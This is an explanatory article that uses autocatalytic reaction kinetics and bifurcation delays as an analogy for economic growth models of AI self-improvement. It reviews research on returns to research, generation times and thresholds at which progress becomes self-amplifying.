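Close to a fold, all these systems behave in nearly the same way. With a suitable choice of units, the equation becomes

dx/dt = m + x²

where m is the distance past the fold. If m is negative, there is a stable fixed point at −√(−m) and an unstable one at +√(−m). They meet when m = 0. If m is positive there is no fixed point, but near x = 0 the speed is only about m, so the system takes a long time to get through.

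Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, derives the delay by integrating the equation. The time from x = −1 to x = 1 is

t = 2 arctan(1/√m)/√m

which approaches π/√m as m becomes small. That is about 31 time units for m = 0.01 and 314 for m = 0.0001, so a system a hundred times closer to the fold takes ten times as long. Kuehn notes that the same square-root law holds for any ordinary smooth fold, however many variables the system has.

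The slow region is called the ghost of the vanished fixed points. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) defines it by the place where the system comes closest to satisfying the conditions for a fixed point.

The cubic reactor shows how misleading the delay can be. With k = 1 per hour and k₀ = 0.01 per hour, ignition requires a residence time of 5.60 hours. Suppose two reactors start full of pure raw material, one with a residence time of 5.54 hours, 1% short of the fold, and the other with 5.65 hours, 1% past it.

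| Hours since the start | Converted, 1% short of the fold | Converted, 1% past the fold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| 200 | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| 240 | 9.8% | 19% |
| 260 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 280 | 9.8% | 78% |

After 50 hours the two readings differ by 0.6 percentage points, although one reactor will stay at about 10% indefinitely and the other will ignite. The second reactor then takes another 150 hours to go from 9.4% to 13.5%. Its growth slows for much of the first 100 hours, so extrapolating from the early readings would suggest it was about to level off.

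Random disturbances do not shorten this delay much. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, simulated the passage 30 times at each of several noise levels. The average time in the ghost stayed almost constant over a hundredfold range of noise and fell by half only when the noise was much stronger. But near an unstable fixed point, the delay became steadily shorter as they added noise.

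Before the fold, noise can push the system past the unstable fixed point and cause an early switch. According to *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019), the average wait for this grows exponentially with the ratio of the cubed distance between the two fixed points to the variance of the noise, so it can be very long far from the fold and short close to it. Systems near a fold also recover more slowly from small disturbances, which may give some warning.

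In practice the condition often keeps changing while the system responds. *Slow Passage through a Saddle-Node Bifurcation in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2023) includes the example

dy/dt = y − y³/3 − p

in which p rises at a constant slow rate ε. The upper stable state vanishes at p = 2/3, but y does not drop to the lower one until p is larger. For small ε the overshoot is about 2.3ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.01 the switch therefore comes at p ≈ 0.78, about 11 time units late. Raising p eight times as fast halves the delay in time but makes the overshoot in p four times as large.

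The delay also leaves time to act. In the reactor 1% past its fold, conversion stays below 13.3% until about hour 195. Until then, returning the residence time to 5.54 hours would bring the reactor back to its low state, because 13.3% is the unstable fixed point at that setting. After ignition, the same correction would have almost no effect, and the operator would have to cut the residence time to less than 3.84 hours to return the reactor to its low state.

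## What growth laws do models of AI self-improvement use?

Researchers assume a growth law for AI, usually one from economics, and estimate its constants from past progress. A chemist can find a rate law by running a reaction many times with different starting amounts, but AI has developed only once. No published work seems to have fitted a chemical rate law to AI, so the comparison below is only an analogy, based on the role each term plays in the equations.

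| Autocatalytic reaction | AI self-improvement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Autocatalyst (x) | AI capability, often represented by efficiency | Concentration has a natural unit, and capability does not |
| Uncatalysed step (k₀) | Research by people | k₀ is constant, but the number of researchers grows |
| Feedback constant (k) | AI's contribution to research | Buying more computing power raises it |
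| Raw material (1 − x) | Improvements still to find | They get harder to find long before they run out |
| Plateau (x = 1) | The best possible software for the available hardware | Nobody knows how far away it is |

In the usual equations, computing power multiplies the speed of the whole process, much as warming the flask speeds up a reaction. A shortage of it would slow progress, but it is not the raw material, because finding a better algorithm does not use up any chips. AI could also help produce more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes separate feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production, with delays that lengthen in that order. The models in this section mostly leave out the two chip loops and hold computing power constant.

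### A law from economics

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. For AI, the quantity that grows is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A grew about 2.5-fold a year. The law is

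dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a relative growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β), so with a constant workforce, each doubling of efficiency divides the relative growth rate by 2^β.

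If β is above zero, a constant number of human researchers would therefore produce slower-than-exponential growth. Efficiency has grown roughly exponentially, but so has the research workforce, so the trend in efficiency alone is not enough to determine β.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If efficiency gains also make the systems cheaper to run, the amount of AI labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Replacing L with CA gives

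dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The power of A on the right is the feedback exponent:

p = 1 + λ − β

A more efficient system enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of research subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower if λ is smaller.

While people and AI share the work, L is H + CA, where H is human labour, provided that their contributions simply add up. If λ and β are both 1, the law becomes

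dA/dt = δH + δCA

This has the same form as Watzky and Finke's two-step scheme before the raw material runs short, with human research as the uncatalysed step. For other values of λ and β, the two contributions are harder to separate.

### Returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the balance between λ and β with a hypothetical company that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

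Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The first doubling then takes 2 months, the second 3 and the third 4.5, so progress slows. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If that pattern continued without limit, the times would add up to 8 months, at which point efficiency would become infinite. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is when the number of papers needed doubles each time. This exactly cancels the doubling of the workforce, so every doubling takes 2 months.

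For real research, Eth and Davidson use the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It follows from the Jones law. If research labour grows at a steady rate g, efficiency settles into growing at the rate for which λg equals β times that rate. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour, and cumulative effort also grows at the rate g, so

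r = λ/β

This means that p exceeds 1 exactly when r does, and that researchers can estimate r from the years before AI did any research by comparing efficiency growth with growth in the human workforce.

Eth and Davidson report an r of about 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) for computer vision, the field with the best data. Estimates for four other fields run from 0.8 to 3.5. After adjusting for gains that these studies leave out, they put r at roughly 1 to 4, or roughly 0.5 to 2 if the hardware stops growing. The historical data therefore do not settle whether growth would speed up.

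Even an exact value of r would not give the strength of the feedback. Substituting β = λ/r into the formula for p gives

p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

| r | p if λ = 1 | p if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.23 |

The value of r determines whether the exponent is above or below 1, and its distance from 1 depends on λ. If much of the work is duplicated, growth is only a little faster than exponential, even with very good returns.

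Growth that slows over time can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example with λ = 1 in which the first doubling takes one month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the present pace, which also includes gains from hardware. At r = 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

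### The quadratic and cubic cases

None of these laws has a ceiling. The simplest way to add one is to multiply the growth rate by the share of possible progress that remains. If K is the highest possible efficiency, p = 1 gives

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

With x = A/K, this is dx/dt = kx(1 − x), the law of quadratic autocatalysis. For p = 2 the same step gives

dx/dt = kK x²(1 − x)

which is cubic autocatalysis.

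The Jones-type law can reach p = 2 only if λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and improvements never get harder to find. If AI follows a law of this type, it should behave more like the quadratic reaction than the cubic one. Forecasters would then avoid the cubic reaction's extreme sensitivity to the starting amount, but they would also have less evidence to work with, because the growth rate would rise only slowly before any takeoff. Feedback loops through chip production could raise p further.

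The added ceiling is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it implies that growth hardly slows until the ceiling is near. Under the quadratic law, a reaction that has used a tenth of its raw material still has 90% of its initial relative growth rate. If the ceiling were ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, the relative growth rate would therefore fall by only 10% over the first nine. Research might get harder much sooner.

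In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat faster-than-exponential growth as possible. They expect limits of some kind to bend the curve into an S shape well before it reaches infinity, but say the point where this would begin is unknown.

### How much progress in a year?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden turned the growth law into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on. Progress needs both thinking and experiments, so they replace L in the Jones law with a combined input:

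R = L^α C^(1−α)

Here α is the weight of labour relative to computing power. Since AI provides the labour, the feedback exponent becomes 1 + λα − β, and r becomes λα/β.

They ran the model many times, drawing four quantities at random from these ranges.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
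| Labour exponent, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the limit of software | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden arrive at their median r of 1.2 through several judgements. They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8 because better training also makes systems more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer use ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030.

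Their medians correspond to p = 1.05, and the extremes of their ranges to values from 0.1 to 1.43. When p is close to 1, small differences in it take a long time to show in the growth. The median speed-up of 8 shortens the software doubling time from an assumed three months to about 11 days. Without a ceiling, efficiency would then grow as follows.

| Number of doublings | Days at p = 0.95 | Days at p = 1 | Days at p = 1.05 |
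|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134 | 114 | 98 |
| 20 | 324 | 228 | 167 |
| 40 | 971 | 456 | 251 |

At p = 1.05, efficiency would become infinite after about 11 months, but the first thousandfold improvement would arrive only 16 days earlier than under exponential growth.

The simulation has a ceiling that works differently from the chemical one. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. A run that starts with the median r of 1.2 therefore stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could instead hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, which would be much more like the way a reaction uses up its raw material.

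"How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?" estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, from hardware and software together. The paper attributes half of that progress to software, so three years of overall AI progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress.

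The 60% depends surprisingly little on the growth law. If the feedback were exactly neutral, software would keep advancing at the speed the initial jump gave it. Six years of software progress in one year would then require a speed-up of at least sixfold, which has a 60% probability under the range they assume. The last column shows the results of the same calculation for the other outcomes.

| Progress achieved | Their simulation | Constant pace after the initial jump |
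|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more within one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more within one year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more within four months | 12% | 0% |

The growth law matters for short bursts of very fast progress, but the one-year figures come almost entirely from the assumed initial speed-up. That assumption is based on forecasters' estimates, a rough economic calculation and small surveys of researchers. The surveys asked how much abundant AI labour would help, and the answers implied that software progress would be 10 to 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, and say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

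Another version of the model starts from present-day AI, with its contribution rising over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%, presumably because this version assumes a higher r and a more distant limit.

### The case for weak returns

The formula for R assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though with diminishing benefit. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Davidson and Houlden's formula has σ = 1. A more general formula, with equal weights and computing power set to 1, is

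R = (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The value of σ makes an enormous difference once AI labour becomes plentiful.

| AI labour multiplied by | Research input, σ = 2 | Research input, σ = 1 | Research input, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour can at most double the research input. Once research input nears that limit, further improvements in AI add almost nothing to research, and the feedback exponent falls back to 1 − β, its value for a constant human workforce. The autocatalysis stops even though many improvements remain to be found.

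Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu raised this possibility in 2025, but their estimates of how far labour can replace computing power in AI research were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, list experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human judgement, data and the computing power for training.

Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck is mild, at least over a modest range. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work by 40%. That implies that progress scales with computing power raised to an exponent of roughly 0.2, compared with 0.3 in Davidson and Houlden's median model. But these answers concern a tenfold change, whereas the simulation begins with 900 times as much labour for the same chips. In response to the bottleneck argument, Eth and Davidson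 argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so constant hardware could run more experiments each year.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that the returns are high enough. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary to stop progress from slowing. He still expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, and adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

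He cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop's strength, but their rough calibration puts the shortfall at a factor of less than two. The difference presumably comes from the inputs. The model can't be used to resolve it, because the hardest quantity to measure is how much a better AI system speeds up the search for algorithms. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe the calibration as very loose in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

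The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, called himself agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. He also questioned how much the answer matters in practice, since AI is already improving fast. By November he doubted that the debate over an imminent intelligence explosion was the right one to have, as he explains in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

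### Growth without infinity

In a growth law of the form dA/dt = kA^p, A becomes infinite at a definite date if p is greater than 1. Nobody expects a real quantity to do this, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the mathematics is misleading even as an approximation.

Part of the problem is the choice of a power law. For a general law dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. This integral is finite when f(A) is A², but infinite when f(A) is A ln A. In the second case, if A starts above 1, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Its growth rate rises forever and it eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

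Only a narrow family of laws behaves like this under a differential equation. Ord's main argument is that the family becomes much larger when the model includes the generation time, which is the time an improvement takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. In a differential equation, each tiny gain speeds up research immediately, but in practice somebody has to design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute.

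For example, if p = 2 and A = 1 at t = 0, the equation dA/dt = A² gives A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Suppose instead that A is updated only once every 0.1 time units, and research runs at a constant speed between updates.

| Time | Continuous feedback | Generation time of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 6.1 |
| 1.2 | – | 20 |
| 1.5 | – | 16,250 |
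| 1.6 | – | 26 million |

In the delayed version, A still grows explosively, but it never becomes infinite, because by any given date the loop has turned a finite number of times and each turn has added a finite amount.

A true singularity requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to more than any limit. Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity, however much each turn contributes.

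Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A loop that rewrites the software tools around a finished model can take seconds, but one that improves the methods for a model's main training run takes months, and one that develops a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model, the results hardly changed, but they assumed that training runs could keep getting shorter as progress sped up.

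Ord suggests that if the generation time has a lower limit, AI would grow in four phases. It would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. Its growth rate would then rise as AI took over the work and shortened the generation time. Once the generation time reached its limit, growth would be exponential again, but faster, and it would finally flatten as AI approached some ceiling. Cubic autocatalysis is closer to this pattern than quadratic autocatalysis because its growth rate also rises and then falls, but it lacks the long period of steady fast growth.

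A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that a singularity is approaching. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow any exponential but never become infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the form of the growth law is already known. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times. He also notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

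### The choice of scale

These exponents all depend on how researchers measure capability. Ord's example is chess, where programs' Elo ratings, the standard scale of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is essentially a logarithm of the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown exponentially.

Changes of scale can also turn one rate law into another. Suppose that A follows a law with exponent p, and that someone prefers to measure B = A^m, where m is positive. Then B follows a law with exponent

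1 + (p − 1)/m

If p is 1.5 when measured with A, it is 2 with the square root of A and 1.25 with the square of A. Whether AI is "quadratic" or "cubic" is therefore partly a matter of convention. These changes of scale leave p on the same side of 1, but taking a logarithm can change that too, since it turns exponential growth into linear growth.

Measuring efficiency avoids part of the problem, because the number of copies that a set of chips can run is an ordinary count. But a model of efficiency describes a growing workforce of equally clever researchers rather than growing intelligence. To include smarter systems, Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many extra copies an increase in capability is worth. Their sources suggested conversion factors of about 1.7 and 2.5, and they chose 2. Without that doubling, the rest of their adjustments would bring r to about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress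 would slow from the start. When they counted only efficiency, with a different set of adjustments, they got an r of 1 to 2.

Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the scale, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as success rate. An AI system's average time between failures could become infinite when its success rate reached 100%, which would be impressive but not extraordinary. Ord warns of the same problem with METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of tasks in the test, but it could still lack abilities that the test does not cover.

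## Where do these models place the point of self-amplification?

As long as people do most AI research, AI's feedback adds to progress but doesn't drive it. Two papers from 2026 define the point where this changes. One uses a reproduction number like the one used for diseases, and the other uses elasticity, an economic measure of how strongly one quantity responds to another.

### A reproduction number for AI research

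Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability, x, by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Capability grows at the speed

dx/dt = b f(x) e^Φ

Here b is the baseline rate, the speed of research without feedback from AI. The factor f(x) falls as improvements get harder to find, which Burtsev calls the hardening of the research frontier. The factor e^Φ is the speed-up from AI's feedback.

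A better AI system can make later research more productive. The recursive gain, a, is the strength of that effect under ideal conditions, and χ is the share of it that survives testing, integration, training and deployment. Each unit of capability therefore adds χa to Φ. The effect arrives after a delay τ, so Φ at any moment depends on AI capability at a time τ earlier. χ can be high even when people are part of the process, for example if reviewers check AI-written work efficiently. It is low if an autonomous system's results keep failing evaluation.

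Let h be the hardening rate, the proportional fall in f for each unit of capability. The recursive reproduction number (not the research input R of the previous section) is

R = χa/h

Suppose a small step in capability could raise research productivity by 3%, but only two thirds of that gain gets through the pipeline. If the same step also makes research 1% less productive because the easier improvements are gone, R is 2% divided by 1%, or 2.

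To see what R controls, imagine two identical companies, one of which makes a lucky discovery and moves slightly ahead. If ξ is its lead in capability and v is the current speed of progress, then

dξ/dt = −vhξ(t) + vχaξ(t − τ)

The leading company faces harder problems, which shrinks its lead at the rate vh. It also has better AI, which increases the lead at the rate vχa after the delay. The two effects cancel when R = 1, however long the delay is. The lead grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

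The speed v multiplies both effects, so it does not affect which is larger. Doubling the research budget could double the speed of progress and leave R unchanged. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. The delay τ does not move the threshold either, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. Even with unlimited research speed, the lead can multiply by at most R in each period τ. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the lead could double at most once every six months.

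In the flow reactor, an autocatalyst with a reproduction number (R) below 1 washes out, but in Burtsev's model AI keeps improving when R is below 1, because the baseline research continues.

### Four scenarios

Burtsev simulates the model with today's capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current research approach at x = 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many valuable tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much higher level of performance, at 0.8. Research productivity falls as (1 − x)². The surviving share χ is 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), which is one half today and approaches 1. The delay is half a year. These choices give

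R = aχ(1 − x)/2

As a baseline, he assumes that AGI would take 24 years from 2026 without any feedback. He bases this on two expert surveys with median dates of 2047 and 2050. But the experts were estimating when such AI would actually arrive, so they may already have allowed for AI's help with research.

| Gain, a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
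|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev had no direct estimates of the gain, the hardening or how quickly χ rises, and chose values that produce clearly different outcomes.

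In the two fastest scenarios, R is already above 1 at the start, at 1.5 and 3.75. They show what happens if AI research has already crossed the threshold, so they don't include the upward crossing itself. R later falls back below 1, at x = 0.67 with a gain of 6 and at x = 0.87 with a gain of 15, because the remaining improvements have become so hard to find.

R crosses 1 from below only in the scenario with a gain of 3. It passes 1 after nearly three years, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again some five years later, well before AGI. Near the peak, a lead grows by only about 0.5% a year, so it would take more than 130 years to double. Even without the delay, the speed of progress would rise by less than 2% while R is above 1, and the delay makes the rise smaller. Until AGI, the speed stays within about 14% of its starting value, so a plot of x over time is almost a straight line and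 no realistic measurement of capability would reveal the crossing.

Crossing the threshold doesn't have much effect. With a gain of 2.8 instead of 3, R peaks at 0.99 and never reaches the threshold. If we ignore the delay, AGI then arrives about half a year later than with a gain of 3, and ASI about two years later. Feedback can also have a large effect far below the threshold. With a gain of 0.5, R never exceeds 0.18, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback.

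AI could also cross the threshold more than once, because a scientific breakthrough could extend the frontier. In the scenario with a gain of 3, R has fallen to 0.45 by x = 0.7. If a new approach then raised the limit from x = 1 to x = 2, R would jump to 1.95. Burtsev therefore expects that AI could go through several periods of self-amplification, each ending as researchers use up the opportunities opened by a new approach.

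### The elasticity condition

Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held constant. If 1% more researchers make progress 0.6% faster, the elasticity of progress to researchers is 0.6. The elasticity is the slope of the curve on a graph with logarithmic axes, and for a power law it is the exponent.

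The relevant elasticity is that of algorithmic progress, dA/dt, with respect to the current level of algorithmic efficiency, A. When this elasticity is constant, it equals the feedback exponent p, so the relative growth rate of A rises if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when the total elasticity exceeds 1 while inputs such as staff and computing power stay constant.

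The total comes from multiplying the elasticities along each route from A back to dA/dt and adding the results. One route is direct, and its elasticity is below 1 if past progress makes further progress harder. Another, the core feedback loop, runs through AI capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct route contributes 0.5, that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The core loop then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If AI became more useful and the research speedup rose to 0.7%, the total would be 1.06 and growth would accelerate.

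This calculation depends on the scale for A, the quantity whose growth is in question, but not on the scale for capability. Squaring the capability measure would double the 0.8 and halve the 0.5, leaving their product the same.

The two criteria coincide if A is the cost efficiency whose logarithm is Burtsev's x. The speed of x is then the relative growth rate of A, so without a delay, R is above 1 exactly when the total elasticity is above 1.

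For the Jones-type law of the previous section, the condition becomes very simple. Suppose that human and AI labour add up, and let s be AI's share of the effective total. The core loop then contributes λs and the direct route 1 − β, so the total exceeds 1 when λs is larger than β. Since the returns to research, r, are λ/β, this means

rs > 1

and rs is also Burtsev's R when there is no delay. With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, growth would start to accelerate once AI supplied 83% of effective research labour. At r = 2 it would take half, and at r = 4 a quarter. If r is below 1, even full automation is not enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes the usual version of this test, in which AI does all the research. Then s is 1 and only r matters.

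The threshold is at a definite share of automation only if labour simply adds up. If people remain essential for some tasks, the elasticity can rise above 1 and then fall again.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations, which they call growth spurts, because AI will probably help with some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI helps improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, and cutting it to zero reduces the total by 50%. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double, however much the AI-assisted process improves.

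A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has little room left for improvement. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already reach 50% of the highest possible efficiency, they can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures, where checking takes many.

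During a spurt, the total elasticity may really be above 1, but a forecaster would be wrong to extrapolate from it without knowing which part of the work was improving and how much more it could improve.

The acceleration may also be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones with economic value. The core loop depends only on the narrow ones. If each gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities less than the last, algorithmic progress could accelerate while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy does not.

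### The criteria applied to chemical reactions

Rate laws for chemical reactions provide a check on both criteria, because their full course is known. In Burtsev's model with a constant baseline and no delay, a company that starts two weeks ahead stays two weeks ahead, since both companies follow the same curve. Its lead in capability grows only if that curve gets steeper, so R > 1 just means that the curve of x over time bends upward.

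By this test, quadratic autocatalysis amplifies itself until half the material has reacted. If x is the fraction converted, the catalyst contributes 1/x to the gain and the shrinking raw material contributes 1/(1 − x) to the hardening, so their ratio is R = (1 − x)/x. R falls from 99 at 1% conversion to 1 at the halfway point. On a logarithmic scale, the same reaction fails the test from the beginning, because its relative growth rate, k(1 − x), can only fall.

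The elasticity of the reaction speed to x is

1 − x/(1 − x) for the quadratic law

2 − x/(1 − x) for the cubic law

The quadratic law's elasticity is therefore below 1 as soon as any product exists, while the cubic law's stays above 1 until half conversion. The table uses a feedback constant of 1 per hour and, for models with an uncatalysed step, k₀ = 0.0001 per hour.

| Rate law | Curve of x bends upward | Elasticity above 1 |
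|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Until 50% | Never |
| Quadratic with uncatalysed step | Until 50% | Never |
| Cubic | Until 67% | Until 50% |
| Cubic with uncatalysed step | From 0.005% to 67% | From 1% to 50% |

The textbook example of autocatalysis never meets the elasticity condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It still goes from no product to half conversion in 9.2 hours when an uncatalysed step is included. AI progress could also stay below the threshold and still be very fast, if its exponential growth had a short doubling time.

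The cubic law with an uncatalysed step is the only one in the table whose elasticity rises through 1. At first, the uncatalysed step adds product at a nearly constant rate, so the relative growth rate falls as the total increases. That rate is lowest, at about 2% an hour, after some 79 hours, when 1% of the material has reacted. The elasticity passes 1 then, about 80 hours before half conversion. The crossing would be a useful early sign, but it comes when relative growth is slowest.

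If outside inputs are constant, relative growth always stops falling and starts rising when the elasticity rises through 1. In AI research, outside inputs are far from constant. Companies have been hiring people and buying chips, which could completely hide the low point in relative growth. Finding it would require estimating how fast progress would have been without the extra staff and chips.

For AI, as for autocatalytic reactions, the point of self-amplification depends on the choice of scale. As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. Saying that AI has passed the point of self-amplification therefore means little without specifying which quantity is accelerating.

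### Two conditions at once

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of progress hides two separate requirements, capability and efficiency. In his model, research consists of many different tasks, and strength in some cannot fully make up for weakness in others. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, which grows over time, and efficiency is AI's output per unit of computing power on those tasks. The model holds the stock of chips and the number of people constant.

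Tadepalli defines one return for AI efficiency and another for AI capability, both similar to r, and growth keeps accelerating only if the lower of the two is above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI finishes its own tasks ever more quickly, but research has to wait for the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves fast enough, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so total AI labour grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research.

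He estimated from recent trends that the return is 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). A return of 1.07 means that doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
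| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. His model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it may overstate acceleration.

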